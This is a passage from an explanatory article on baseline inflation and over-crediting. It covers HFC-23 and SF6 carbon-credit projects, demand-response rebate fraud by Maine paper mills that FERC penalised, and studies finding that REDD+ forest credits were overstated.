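| Reductions that earned no credits | 3,507 | 5,941 | 34,187 |
| Net over-crediting | 7,977 | −15 | −34,000 |

The middle scenario shows almost no net change, which Munnings and colleagues consider the likely result. At their conversion rate of 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of HFC-23, the scenarios range from a net increase of about 118 million tonnes to a net decrease of 503 million.

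Their summary gives a wider range, from an increase of 147 million tonnes to a decrease of 555 million, based on two other cases, neither of which matches how they think the CDM most likely worked. The increase assumes that Zhonghao Chenguang and Quimobásicos would have made no HCFC-22 without the scheme. The decrease assumes an idealised case in which no plant inflated its baseline and the scheme attracted no plants that would otherwise have closed.

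Comparing the idealised case with the scheme as it ran gives an estimate of the over-crediting that came from inflation in the baseline period. It averages about 3,400 tonnes across the three scenarios, or 8 per cent of the gas that earned credits. This includes any growth beyond the forecast, even growth for ordinary commercial reasons.

The results vary so much because the limits stayed fixed while the projections grew. In the high scenario, most plants soon pass their limits, and anything they destroy above those limits counts as an unpaid reduction. But the growth rate comes from a forecast for all developing countries, where much of the growth took place in new plants. The 12 plants were old, and many of them made only a few per cent more HCFC-22 than their limits. In defending the projects, the World Bank argued that these plants were running close to capacity. If so, they could not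 have tripled their emissions, which undermines the high scenario, the most favourable estimate of the projects' effect.

The low scenario has the opposite weakness. Munnings and colleagues know of no plant in a developing country that installed an incinerator outside the CDM, so it is unlikely that all of them would have done so by 2015. But lower waste ratios could have produced a similar result. If the 12 plants had made the same amount of refrigerant at a ratio of 2 per cent instead of 2.75 per cent, the average cut-off across the CDM, about 27 per cent of their credits would have been excess. This is roughly 11,000 tonnes of HFC-23, close to the over-crediting in the low scenario.

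Even the balance in the middle scenario depends heavily on one Chinese plant (project 193), which accounts for 3,483 of the 5,941 tonnes of reductions that earned no credits. The projection starts from the plant's emissions in 2002, when its waste ratio was 5.80 per cent. By 2004, still without credits, the plant had reduced the ratio to 4.06 per cent. Using the 2004 ratio, with everything else unchanged, would remove well over half of the plant's uncredited reductions. The middle scenario would then show net over-crediting of roughly 2,000 tonnes.

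The CDM's outdated conversion factor favours the scheme. In the low scenario, the plants prevented 33,550 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions, equal to 497 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the rate that Munnings and colleagues use, and could earn 486 million credits. Even in this scenario, the climate would have gained slightly more than the credits allowed others to emit, though plants that produced waste to earn credits would not deserve praise for that.

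### A change of rules in Russia

Russian plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's offset scheme for countries with emission caps. A country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued, which in principle gave governments a reason to check that reductions were real. But Russian industry had shrunk so much after the Soviet Union collapsed that the country had far more allowances than it needed. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that host governments issued 97 per cent of the scheme's credits without international oversight.

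*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes what happened at two chemical sites, in Perm and Kirovo-Chepetsk. Each site had a plant making HCFC-22 and another making sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment. Some SF6 escapes as waste during production. Under the Kyoto Protocol's conversion factor, destroying a tonne of SF6 earned 23,900 credits, about twice as many as destroying a tonne of HFC-23.

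At first, three of the four plants followed the CDM's rules, including its safeguards against creating extra waste. In June 2011 they switched to a new calculation without these safeguards and applied it to all their emissions since January 2010. Credits were selling for more than €10 each, far more than it cost to destroy the gas, so every extra tonne of waste was now profitable. The SF6 plant in Perm joined separately and never had safeguards.

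| Plants | Rules on extra waste | Change in waste |
|---|---|---|
| Both HCFC-22 plants and the SF6 plant in Kirovo-Chepetsk | Safeguards until June 2011, when the plants dropped them with effect from January 2010 | Abrupt rise from the second quarter of 2011 |
| SF6 plant in Perm | No safeguards; approved in 2011–2012, with credits from January 2008 | From 2% of SF6 output historically to 16.9% in 2008–2010 |

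Kollmuss and colleagues report that waste rose to unprecedented levels at the three plants that dropped the safeguards, and stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product rather than higher production. The 16.9 per cent in Perm, also reported in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, is well above the losses that international guidelines for emission inventories assume: 0.2 per cent for most SF6 production, and 8 per cent where customers need very pure gas.

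The Russian records are stronger evidence than the CDM records. Except for two short periods at two plants, CDM plants operated under one set of rules throughout their crediting years, so researchers had to infer what they would have done under others. In Russia, the rules changed at three plants that were already running and filing reports, and waste rose in the same quarter. Growing demand for refrigerant could explain higher output, but not a sudden increase in waste per tonne. The timing also fits a deliberate decision, because the new calculation also covered 2010 but the increase began only in 2011, when managers could still change how they ran their plants.

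This comparison has some limitations. Both sites now use the HaloPolymer name, so what happened at the four plants may reflect one management decision rather than four. The public registry is also missing the HFC-23 projects' monitoring reports for 2008 and 2009, and Perm's report for the first quarter of 2011, just before the increase.

The SF6 plant in Perm is harder to interpret because its project was approved only after most or all of the reported increase. According to a project document on the UNFCCC website, the company had been incinerating both gases since the beginning of 2008. Its managers may have created extra waste in the hope of future credits or overstated past waste when they applied.

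Other discrepancies also raise the possibility that some of the reported waste never existed. The two SF6 projects claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of emissions a year, but Russia's national inventory had put the country's SF6 emissions at only 28 to 53 tonnes a year between 2000 and 2007. In some periods, the two HCFC-22 plants reported burning more HFC-23 than they had formed. From 2012, the Perm plant no longer reported how much HFC-23 it formed.

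The companies originally stated in their project documents that they had already been destroying some HFC-23 before the scheme, which reduced the credits they could claim. In 2011 they said this was inaccurate and that they had destroyed none. The auditor Det Norske Veritas had confirmed the original version, and another auditor, Bureau Veritas Certification, confirmed the new one.

Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the four plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued for periods without safeguards. The estimate is the same whether the plants created the extra waste or only reported it. Either way, a buyer could use each excess credit to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide, and Russia could cancel a spare allowance without reducing its own emissions.

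Neither company responded when *Nature* asked for comment, according to Scientific American. Darby's *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports a response to the wider study from Konrad Raeschke-Kessler, vice-chair of the committee that supervised Joint Implementation. He noted that the study concerned the part of the scheme that countries ran without international oversight, and recommended that countries supervise the whole scheme collectively.

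## Electricity rebates and the arithmetic of raising past consumption

Baseline inflation is much better documented at two paper mills in Maine than at any HFC-23 plant, because electricity meters record consumption at least hourly and American regulators can demand a company's emails and question its managers under oath. Researchers who studied the HFC-23 plants had to infer from annual totals whether managers had raised their baselines before the credits began.

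### How operators set the baseline

Operators of demand-response programmes usually set a customer's baseline by averaging their electricity use in the same hours on recent days without events. They leave out event days because customers cut their use then, and including those days would lower the baseline most for the customers who respond most.

Grid operators differ in which days they average to set a baseline. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) lists the weekday rules of three American operators. PJM, whose region includes Pennsylvania and Maryland, averages the four days of highest use from the last five non-event days. New York's operator averages the highest five of the last ten, and California's averages all ten. Using the highest days makes some allowance for hot weather, when events are more likely and customers use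 more electricity than usual.

Suppose a shop used 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 kilowatt-hours (kWh) between 3 and 4 p.m. on the last five non-event days. Under PJM's rule, its baseline for that hour is 12.5 kWh. If it uses 9 kWh in that hour during an event today, it earns the rebate on 3.5 kWh. If it had wasted another 4 kWh on the day it used 10, its baseline would be 13.25 kWh and it would earn the rebate on 4.25 kWh.

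In some programmes, customers offer reductions themselves, and a day becomes an event day for a customer only if the operator accepts the customer's offer. These customers can influence which days enter their baseline as well as how much electricity they use on those days.

### Two paper mills in Maine

In 2007 ISO New England, the grid operator for the six New England states, ran a programme of this kind. Customers offered a day ahead to cut their electricity use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on working days, at a price of $50 to $1,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh). If the market price was high enough, the operator accepted the offer and paid the market price.

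A new customer's baseline was its average use of grid electricity for each hour of the day over its first five business days. After that, the operator updated the baseline daily by blending in the latest day's use, but skipped any day on which it had accepted an offer from the customer. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale electricity markets, investigated how two mills used these rules. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln Paper and Tissue covers the smaller mill. Another *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), against the energy consultant Richard Silkman, covers the larger mill, owned by Rumford Paper Company.

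The Lincoln mill used about 20 megawatts (MW) day and night. It bought about 16 MW from the grid and generated most of the rest with a 4 MW steam turbine. On each of the five baseline days in July 2007, the mill turned the turbine down by about 3 MW shortly before 7 a.m., bought replacement power, and turned the turbine back up at 6 p.m. The replacement power cost about $10,000 over the five days.

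From 1 August the mill ran the turbine normally all day. Its grid purchases returned to their usual level, and the operator counted the difference between them and the baseline as a reduction. Lincoln offered a reduction on almost every working day, nearly always at the minimum price of $50, which was usually below the market price. Only seven of its offers failed before February 2008, five of them because the mill missed the deadline. Over those six months its baseline fell only from 19.39 to 17.73 MW.

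Rumford did the same on a larger scale. Its mill used about 95 MW and had a 110 MW generator. Silkman, who ran the consultancy Competitive Energy Services, proposed turning the generator down during the baseline days. The mill's daytime grid purchases rose from 5–10 MW to 30–45 MW. Silkman emailed the managers that they could earn back the extra cost, about $120,000, within a week. On the first day the operator paid $36,193 for Rumford's participation. At that rate, the mill's share would cover the cost in about four days.

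| | Lincoln | Rumford |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in own generation on baseline days | About 3 MW | 30–40 MW |
| Cost of replacement power | About $10,000 | About $120,000 |
| Total paid by ISO New England | $445,901 | $3,336,965 |
| Mill's share | $379,016 | $2,836,419 |

Most of the remainder went to Constellation NewEnergy, the power company that enrolled both mills. Silkman's consultancy received $166,841 of Rumford's payments.

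In January 2008 ISO New England told market participants that several customers appeared to be inflating their baselines. Silkman forwarded the presentation to Rumford's managers. He pointed out that if the operator raised the minimum offer, many offers would fail and the baseline would start to adjust. In February the minimum rose from $50 to $121, and neither mill could be as certain as before that its offers would succeed.

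### The defence and the penalties

Lincoln and Silkman did not deny that the mills had turned their generators down. They argued that no rule specified how to run a generator on the baseline days or defined "normal" operation, and that the operator and Constellation had the meter data and never objected. Silkman added that Rumford's grid purchases varied so much that nobody could say what its normal baseline was.

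FERC replied that setting a baseline required a customer only to run its plant as usual, and that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking a specific rule. The timing is the strongest evidence against both mills, which turned their generators down only in the hours that counted towards the baseline, even though buying the power cost them more than generating it. Variable demand can explain an unusual baseline, but not one that was high from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and normal overnight. Lincoln had also checked twice with Constellation that successful offers would freeze its baseline.

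Lincoln also argued that it was being treated unfairly. It called its turbine "pre-existing" demand response, because every megawatt the turbine produced was one less for the grid to supply. A mill that had relied entirely on the grid and then started a generator for the programme would have earned the rebate, and Lincoln argued that a mill already running one should earn it too. HFC-23 plants that had reduced their waste early faced the same disadvantage. But paying Lincoln for its usual practice gave other customers no new benefit, and FERC rejected the argument.

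After the Rumford mill's generator failed in November 2007, ISO New England advised restoring the mill's July baseline. This advice was Silkman's best evidence of official approval, but FERC found that ISO New England did not know how the mill had produced that baseline, so its advice was not an endorsement.

Lincoln also disputed the amount of harm. It calculated that about $155,000 of the payments were for hours when it bought less from the grid than an uninflated baseline would have predicted. FERC refused to deduct this amount because the mill had not intended those reductions. If Lincoln's figure is right, about a third of the payments resulted from ordinary variation in the mill's purchases, and the rest from baseline inflation.

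In August 2013 FERC assessed a $5 million penalty against Lincoln and ordered it to return its $379,016 with interest. Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur agreed that the mill had committed fraud but objected that the calculation counted the duration of the scheme twice. She would have set the penalty at $2.08 million. FERC assessed $1.25 million against Silkman personally. Rumford had already settled in March.

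These penalties were not necessarily final, because Lincoln and Silkman had chosen a procedure under which FERC had to go to federal court if they did not pay, and the court could review the penalties from scratch.

### The Camden Yards stadium

FERC's other case from that year concerned a different kind of false reduction. Enerwise Global Technologies enrolled electricity customers in PJM's programmes. One customer was the Maryland Stadium Authority, for the Camden Yards baseball stadium in Baltimore. In 2009 the authority took part as a "guaranteed load drop" customer in a programme that no longer exists, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

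According to Mondaq's *Enerwise Global Technologies, Inc*, Enerwise misrepresented how many megawatts the stadium could reliably provide. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) ended the investigation, and Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty and commit $500,000 to technology. The charge, as described by Mondaq, concerns the size of the promised reduction, so the case is weaker evidence of baseline inflation than the paper mills are.

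Wang and Tang repeat an example from the economist Severin Borenstein, in which customers switched on all the lights in an unnamed stadium during the day to increase their chance of a large rebate.

### Experienced customers around Philadelphia

The enforcement cases show that baseline inflation happened, but not how common it was. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing?*, looked for it among 71 Philadelphia-area customers who sold reductions through PJM between January 2010 and August 2011. The customers included colleges, hospitals and commercial businesses.

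Chen and Kleit had records of each customer's baseline and actual use during events, but not of its use at other times, so they could not directly measure how far baselines exceeded what customers would otherwise have used. Instead, they tested whether baselines rose more than weather and general demand could explain, and whether customers chose event days that would make their baselines too high.

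The average baseline rose by 15 per cent over the period, while peak demand in the area rose by 1 to 2 per cent. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because many small customers left during the first winter, which would have raised the average even if nobody's baseline had changed.

Comparing each customer with itself avoids that problem. Chen and Kleit did this, allowing for the weather on earlier non-event days, and found that a customer's baseline rose by about 0.9 kWh for every additional hour of event experience. At the average experience of roughly 900 hours, that is about 800 kWh, or 7 per cent of the average baseline. Manipulation could explain the increase, but so could growth in the customers' businesses, because event experience also accumulates over time.

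A customer can inflate its baseline by choosing the days on which it offers reductions. Chen and Kleit give the example of a shipyard that uses 100 MWh an hour on Mondays and Tuesdays, when it makes steel, and 60 MWh an hour from Wednesday to Friday, when it assembles ships. If it offers reductions only from Wednesday to Friday, its baseline comes from Mondays and Tuesdays. PJM then pays it for cutting 40 MWh an hour, although it is following its normal schedule.

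Hot weather creates a similar opportunity. Electricity is expensive on hot days, so a customer that genuinely plans to cut its use gains most by offering reductions then. A customer that wants a high baseline can instead make no offers during the heat, when air conditioning raises its consumption, and offer a reduction on the first cool day. The price is lower that day, but the baseline still reflects the hot days, so the customer appears to have cut its use. Chen and Kleit call such a day a "seemingly unattractive free-money opportunity".

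Inexperienced customers tended to avoid these days, but experienced ones became more likely to choose them. In the model that Chen and Kleit prefer, customers switched after about 500 hours of events, which an average customer would accumulate in about 40 event days. But the coefficients in two other models imply a switch after only 12 to 14 hours, or about one event day. Experience mattered in all three models, but their estimates differ too much to establish how long customers took to learn.

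Experienced customers may also have chosen cool days innocently, because it was easier to turn down air conditioning when nobody needed it much. Others may have noticed that their baseline was too generous, though they had not planned it. That would be adverse selection in which days customers chose, rather than in whether they joined. In either case, PJM would overpay without the customer having to waste any electricity.

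During the study period, PJM subtracted part of the customer's retail electricity rate from the rebate. From April 2012 it paid the full wholesale price, as FERC's Order 745 required. Chen and Kleit warned that this stronger incentive could make manipulation worse than in their data.

### A trial with households in Anaheim

A trial with a control group can estimate what customers would have used without the rebate. Wolak (2006), in *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing*, analysed a randomised trial involving 123 households in Anaheim, California, between June and October 2005. Ellman and Xiao (2021), in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, cite this trial as evidence that customers may manipulate their baselines.

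Households that could earn rebates used 12 per cent less electricity than the control group during the peak hours of event days. But the utility paid rebates on almost seven times the reduction Wolak estimated the events had caused, so each kilowatt-hour actually saved cost it nearly seven times the advertised rebate.

Wolak attributes the trial's over-crediting to an overly generous method of setting the baseline. Baseline inflation may have contributed, because households in the rebate group used more electricity than the control group on non-event days, and much of their estimated reduction came from that higher use. On the days just before and after events, however, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The trial is strong evidence of over-crediting, but it does not establish that households deliberately raised their baselines.

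### When using more electricity pays

Ellman and Xiao work out when a customer gains by inflating its baseline. Suppose the baseline is the average of the customer's use on the last N non-event days, and the utility pays a rebate of r for every kilowatt-hour below it. If the customer uses one extra kilowatt-hour on a non-event day, its baseline rises by 1/N of a kilowatt-hour for as long as that day remains in the average. Every event during that time pays r/N more. If the customer expects M such events, the extra kilowatt-hour is worth

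M × r / N

A customer gains by inflating its baseline as long as the extra rebate from using one more kilowatt-hour exceeds the price of that kilowatt-hour. Suppose the rebate is $1 per kilowatt-hour, the baseline is a five-day average, and three events are expected. Using one extra kilowatt-hour on one of the five days raises the baseline by 0.2 kilowatt-hours, which earns $0.20 at each event, or $0.60 in total. If electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the customer makes $0.40 on each extra kilowatt-hour, even if it only heats an empty room.

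The cost of extra consumption is the price of the electricity minus any benefit from using it. Extra air conditioning may be worth something to the customer, so it costs less than running appliances for no purpose. Each additional kilowatt-hour also tends to cost more than the last. The customer may be able to add the first one cheaply by charging a battery during the hours that count toward the baseline, but may have to waste electricity to add the next. The customer keeps adding consumption until the next kilowatt-hour would cost more than M × r / N.

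The customer's choice is simpler on event days because consumption on those days never enters a later baseline. The customer only has to compare the rebate with the cost of cutting its use that day. The formula is exact if the customer also pays r for every kilowatt-hour above its baseline during an event. Without that charge, a higher baseline is sometimes worth less than the formula gives.

The formula also fits the paper mills. The operator accepted their offers on roughly 125 days, and the initial baseline was a five-day average, so each extra megawatt-hour they bought in the baseline period earned the rebate about 25 times. ISO New England's total payments were about 28 times the cost of the extra power for Rumford and about 29 times for Lincoln, excluding the $155,000 that the Lincoln mill attributed to unusually low purchases. The match is rough because electricity prices changed from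 day to day and the mills' baselines moved a little.

### How often events happen

M depends on how often the utility calls events. Suppose each day has the same probability p of being an event day and the programme continues for a long time. A customer can then expect p/(1 − p) events between one non-event day and the next. Each non-event day stays in the baseline for N of these intervals, so M = N × p/(1 − p). Putting this into the formula gives the value of an extra kilowatt-hour:

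r × p/(1 − p)

| Share of days with events | Value of one extra kWh with a $1 rebate |
|---|---|
| 2% | $0.02 |
| 16.7% | $0.20 |
| 37.5% | $0.60 |
| 50% | $1.00 |
| 95% | $19.00 |

If electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, even completely wasteful consumption is profitable when more than one day in six has an event. The last row shows why the mills' ability to freeze their baselines mattered so much. By making nearly every working day an event day, they could collect payments for months on a few days of extra purchases.

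Many programmes have far fewer events. Ellman and Xiao simulated customers in one run by Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, which pays $3 per kilowatt-hour and tells customers to expect about three events each summer. If events are equally likely on every day of a 150-day season, an extra kilowatt-hour is worth about 6 cents in expected rebates. This is too little to justify running an appliance needlessly when electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. But a customer with an efficient battery can shift a kilowatt-hour into the relevant hours for only 2 cents, the cost of the energy the battery loses.

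In the simulation, too, customers with batteries inflated their baselines throughout the season. The utility's cost per kilowatt-hour actually saved rose by 50 per cent as a result. When customers knew that two consecutive days each had a 50 per cent chance of an event, they also ran appliances unnecessarily in the days beforehand, and the utility's cost was 70 per cent higher than without baseline inflation.

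Customers do not need perfect forecasts to benefit from inflating their baselines. Ellman and Xiao estimated the probability of events from New York temperatures and then added errors to the weather forecast. With errors of about 5 degrees, customers still obtained 90 per cent of the benefit they would have had with the true probabilities. Even customers who assumed the same probability every day did better by inflating their baselines than by leaving them alone.

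### Which days enter the average

In the simple case above, a longer averaging period does not change the incentive to inflate the baseline. Each day counts for less but stays in the baseline for longer, and the two effects cancel out exactly, which is why N does not appear in the final formula. They may not cancel out if events cluster in a few weeks or the season is about to end.

Wang and Tang simulated baselines that averaged all of the last three to seven days, and found almost the same amount of manipulation at each length. In Ellman and Xiao's simulation, shorter baseline periods generally led to more inflation, but the pattern was uneven.

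It matters more whether the operator averages all the days or only those with the highest use. Ellman and Xiao found more inflation when the baseline used only the highest half of the days, because a customer could raise the baseline by wasting electricity on fewer days. Wang and Tang found that customers manipulated a seven-day baseline least when it used six or all seven of the days. They also show that using only a few of the highest days encourages customers to consume even more when their use is already high. A rule designed to allow for hot weather can therefore increase demand on hot days without events.

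### Charges for exceeding the baseline

Some programmes charge customers who use more than their baseline during an event, while others pay them nothing. Consolidated Edison does not charge customers who participate directly, but if a customer participates as part of a group, the utility subtracts any excess from the group's total reduction.

A charge gives customers a reason to respond even on days when their use is unusually high. But it also makes a higher baseline more valuable, because the higher baseline reduces the charge. Ellman and Xiao simulated both rules for customers whose normal use varied widely from day to day:

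| Customer's battery | Cost of shifting 1 kWh | Utility's cost per kWh saved, without a charge | Utility's cost per kWh saved, with a charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | $0.02 | $5.20 | $4.40 |
| Less efficient | $0.05 | $3.00 | $4.40 |

The advertised rebate was $3 in every case. With an efficient battery, inflation was so cheap that customers did it with or without the charge, and the charge reduced the utility's costs. With a less efficient battery, the charge increased those costs, apparently because it made inflation profitable. Under the formula, an extra kilowatt-hour costs 5 cents and is worth about 6 cents when the charge applies. Without the charge, it is worth nothing at events where the customer would exceed its baseline anyway, which probably brings its average value below 5 cents.

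Wang and Tang tested rebates of 6, 12 and 18 cents per kilowatt-hour when electricity cost 12 cents, and baseline manipulation increased with the rebate. At 6 cents, it almost disappeared if the baseline averaged all of the last seven days. But a smaller rebate also gives customers less reason to cut their use during events.

### Automated controllers

Planning for a whole season is harder than deciding for a single day, because today's consumption affects several later baselines and nobody knows exactly when events will occur. Few households would do the calculation, but Ellman and Xiao point out that automated controls can act for them. Their algorithm finds the best plan quickly, even for a season of several months.

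The algorithm starts with the last day of the season and works backwards. For each possible record of recent consumption, it compares the cost of using more or less today with the effect on expected future rebates. If the baseline is a simple average and customers pay for exceeding it, the controller can instead estimate M and apply the formula each day.

Wang and Tang model the same choice as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which each action affects the situation that follows. A customer who exceeds its baseline receives no rebate and pays no penalty. They prove that a customer maximising its total benefit will use at most its normal amount on event days and at least that amount on other days.

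They also found that such a customer cuts its use during an event only if its baseline is above a certain threshold, because below that the rebate would not make up for the inconvenience. A customer may therefore inflate its baseline partly to make responding to the next event worthwhile. In this case, the utility pays for both a real reduction and the inflated part of the baseline.

Wang and Tang estimated the size of the effect using consumption data from one apartment, with simulated events on about 30 per cent of days. Events are far less frequent in Consolidated Edison's programme, and one apartment cannot represent customers in general, but their proof does not depend on these data. The effect also does not require anyone to set out to deceive the utility. A controller programmed only to maximise a household's benefit over the season would raise consumption on ordinary days whenever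 the expected rebates exceeded the cost.

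## Credit for savings that would have happened anyway

HFC-23 plants are the best-known case of baseline inflation, but credits from several other kinds of project were less likely to represent real reductions. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of published evidence, gives these estimates:

| Type of project | Share of credits that represent real reductions |
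|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| SF6 destruction | 16% |
| Improved cookstoves | 11% |
| All types studied | 16% |

In the main studies of forest and cookstove projects, baselines were too high because developers used forecasts and assumptions that overstated how much forest would have been cleared or wood burned without the project. The studies do not report that anyone cleared more trees or burned more wood to raise a baseline. Choosing a convenient assumption can be as deliberate as turning down a generator for the same purpose, but it changes only the calculation.

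One way to tell this kind of credit from inflation by conduct is to check whether the participant ever emitted or consumed at the baseline rate. The paper mills in Maine did buy power at their baseline rate for five days, and the meters recorded it correctly. A protected forest may never have lost trees at the rate in its baseline. If a participant did once reach its baseline, the timing also helps tell the two apart, because there is no reason for emissions from a factory that is gradually becoming cleaner to peak just when the regulator is collecting data.

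### How developers forecast deforestation

Avoided-deforestation (REDD+) projects earn credits for protecting forest that people would otherwise have cleared. Verra, which has certified the most voluntary REDD+ projects, issues credits only after an auditor has checked how much forest is still standing. But the auditor compares that amount with a baseline fixed in advance, and under Verra's older rules the project's developer calculated the baseline.

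The developer chose a reference area, usually outside the project, and measured how fast people had cleared it. The developer then projected that rate forward using an average, a fitted trend or a more elaborate model. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods that Verra approved. Three required the reference area to face roughly the same pressures as the project, and the fourth did not define how similar the two areas had to be.

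Suppose a project protects 100,000 hectares of forest and loses 200 hectares a year. If the developer picks a remote reference area that loses 0.3 per cent of its forest a year, the baseline is 300 hectares and the project earns credits for saving 100. Picking an area near a road that loses 0.9 per cent raises the baseline to 900 hectares and the credited saving to 700. Tripling the baseline multiplies the credits by seven, although the project loses the same amount of forest in both cases.

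The choice of period matters in the same way. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon fell sharply between 2004 and 2012, largely because of government policy. A forecast based on earlier years credits a project with reductions that the government achieved. Baselines normally lasted ten years, so an outdated forecast could keep producing excess credits for years.

Developers had little reason to clear forest to raise their baselines. The reference area was often on other people's land, and Verra required the project's own area to be fully forested at the start.

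### Testing the forecasts with synthetic controls

A synthetic control is a weighted combination of similar, unprotected sites. Researchers choose the weights so that the combination matches the project's past deforestation, then see what happens to those sites after the project begins. In this invented example, three-quarters of site A plus one-quarter of site B matches the project exactly in the first three years:

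| Hectares cleared | Site A | Site B | Synthetic control | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 10 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Year 3 | 12 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Year 4, after the project begins | 6 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

A developer who extended the earlier trend would forecast 16 hectares of clearing for year 4 and claim to have saved 11. But clearing fell everywhere that year, perhaps because beef became cheaper, and the saving relative to the synthetic control was 2 hectares. To judge whether a saving of that size could be due to chance, researchers run the same comparison on sites that had no project.

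West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, applied this method to 12 Verra-certified projects. They built the controls from properties in a Brazilian land register, matching them on past deforestation, accessibility and physical features. Four projects consistently lost less forest than their controls, but only one, Maísa, did so by more than chance could explain. Nearly 40 per cent of Maísa's credits may still have been excess.

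In 11 of the 12 cases, the developer's baseline was higher than deforestation in the synthetic control. The exception was the Suruí project, the only one whose developers had not simply assumed that historical trends would continue. But the project's synthetic control matched past deforestation poorly, so this is weak evidence that its forecasting method was better.

Brazil's success in reducing deforestation could explain much of the gap there, but it cannot explain the results of a later study of six countries that had no comparable decline. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) examined projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, Tanzania, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Of the 26 sites with usable controls, six showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. The developers of the 18 projects with enough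 published data to compare credits had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. The researchers judged 5.5 million of these, or 6.2 per cent, to be real.

West and colleagues suggest three reasons for the high baselines: developers forecast badly, the rules kept baselines fixed while conditions changed, and some developers exaggerated to sell more credits. Their method measures the gap between forecast and control, which would look the same whether the developer was mistaken or dishonest.

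### The replies

Verra called both studies "patently unreliable". It objected that the controls ignored forest type, farming practices and other local causes of deforestation, and that each control combined only a handful of sites. It also argued that the researchers had probably chosen sites under little threat, whereas developers choose forests that are in danger.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made a more detailed case against the six-country study. They included staff of the forest-mapping company Space Intelligence and a member of a Verra advisory group. One of their objections concerns the satellite data. Suppose a map detects a share d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share f of standing forest as cleared. If the project and control areas are the same size, the false alarms partly cancel out, and

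measured saving = true saving × (d − f)

In wet tropical forest, d is about 0.83 and f about 0.002, so the map shows 83 per cent of the true saving. In the drier forests of southern and eastern Africa, Mitchard and colleagues put d at 0.19 and f at 0.08. A project there that stopped all clearing would appear to have stopped only 11 per cent of it.

They also found that some control sites were poor matches. For one Congolese project in dense rainforest, three of the four control sites were mostly savanna. Under stricter tests of whether the controls followed the projects' earlier deforestation, 24 of 30 failed. Removing one step in the selection of control sites reversed the result for seven sites.

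Finally, they found two calculation errors. West and colleagues had compared real savings with the credits developers expected, which exceeded the credits Verra issued, and had used the wrong deforestation totals when converting hectares to carbon. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from the published 6.1 per cent to 9.8 per cent.

These objections weaken the verdicts on individual projects, especially in Africa, much more than they weaken the overall finding. Adjusting for the errors expected in wet forest raises the 9.8 per cent figure only to about 12 per cent.

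Verra preferred a study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, which found that REDD+ projects had reduced deforestation by 47 per cent in their first five years. But a project can halve deforestation and still receive far too many credits. In that study, protected sites lost about 0.2 per cent of their forest a year and similar unprotected sites lost 0.4 per cent. A developer who set the baseline at 1 per cent would receive credits for a saving of 0.8 percentage points a year, four times the real saving of 0.2 points.

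### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Tang and colleagues studied 52 projects in a 2025 paper in *Science*. According to a summary by iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, about a third of the project areas had significantly less deforestation than their synthetic controls. Only about 35 million of up to 228 million credits probably represented real reductions. In Colombia, most projects had claimed a deforestation risk more than ten times the researchers' estimate.

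Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. West is a co-author, and two of the six evaluations are the studies described above, so this is not a fully independent check. Deforestation was lower than in the controls in 36 of the 44 projects. But together the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 26.5. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio was about 4. Three projects had saved more forest than they claimed.

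They also tested the complaint that global satellite maps miss deforestation. In 36 project areas, a European Union map showed more clearing than the developers' own maps, with a median loss of 0.26 per cent a year compared with 0.17 per cent. The EU map covers moist tropical forest, so the result does not settle whether global maps miss deforestation in Africa's drier forests.

Only 17 projects had published maps of their reference areas. These areas were generally easier to reach than the projects and had less forest left. In one Peruvian case, the average travel time was 13.8 hours in the reference area and 25.5 hours in the project. For these 17 projects, Swinfield and colleagues started with the independent estimate of avoided deforestation and replaced its parts one by one with the developers' choices:

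| How avoided deforestation was estimated | Median, % of forest per year |
|---|---|
| Independent controls and satellite maps | 0.18 |
| Developers' deforestation figures for the project areas | 0.20 |
| Developers' reference areas as well | 0.64 |
| Allowing for developers' maps showing less clearing in the reference areas | 0.35 |
| Developers' certified estimates, including their forecasts | 0.95 |

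Reference areas raised the estimate considerably, but forecasting raised it most. The exact split is uncertain because the sample is small and the forecasting step includes everything the other steps leave unexplained. Developers could also choose between approved methods. For four projects, one approved method would have given results close to the independent estimates.

### Verra's central baselines

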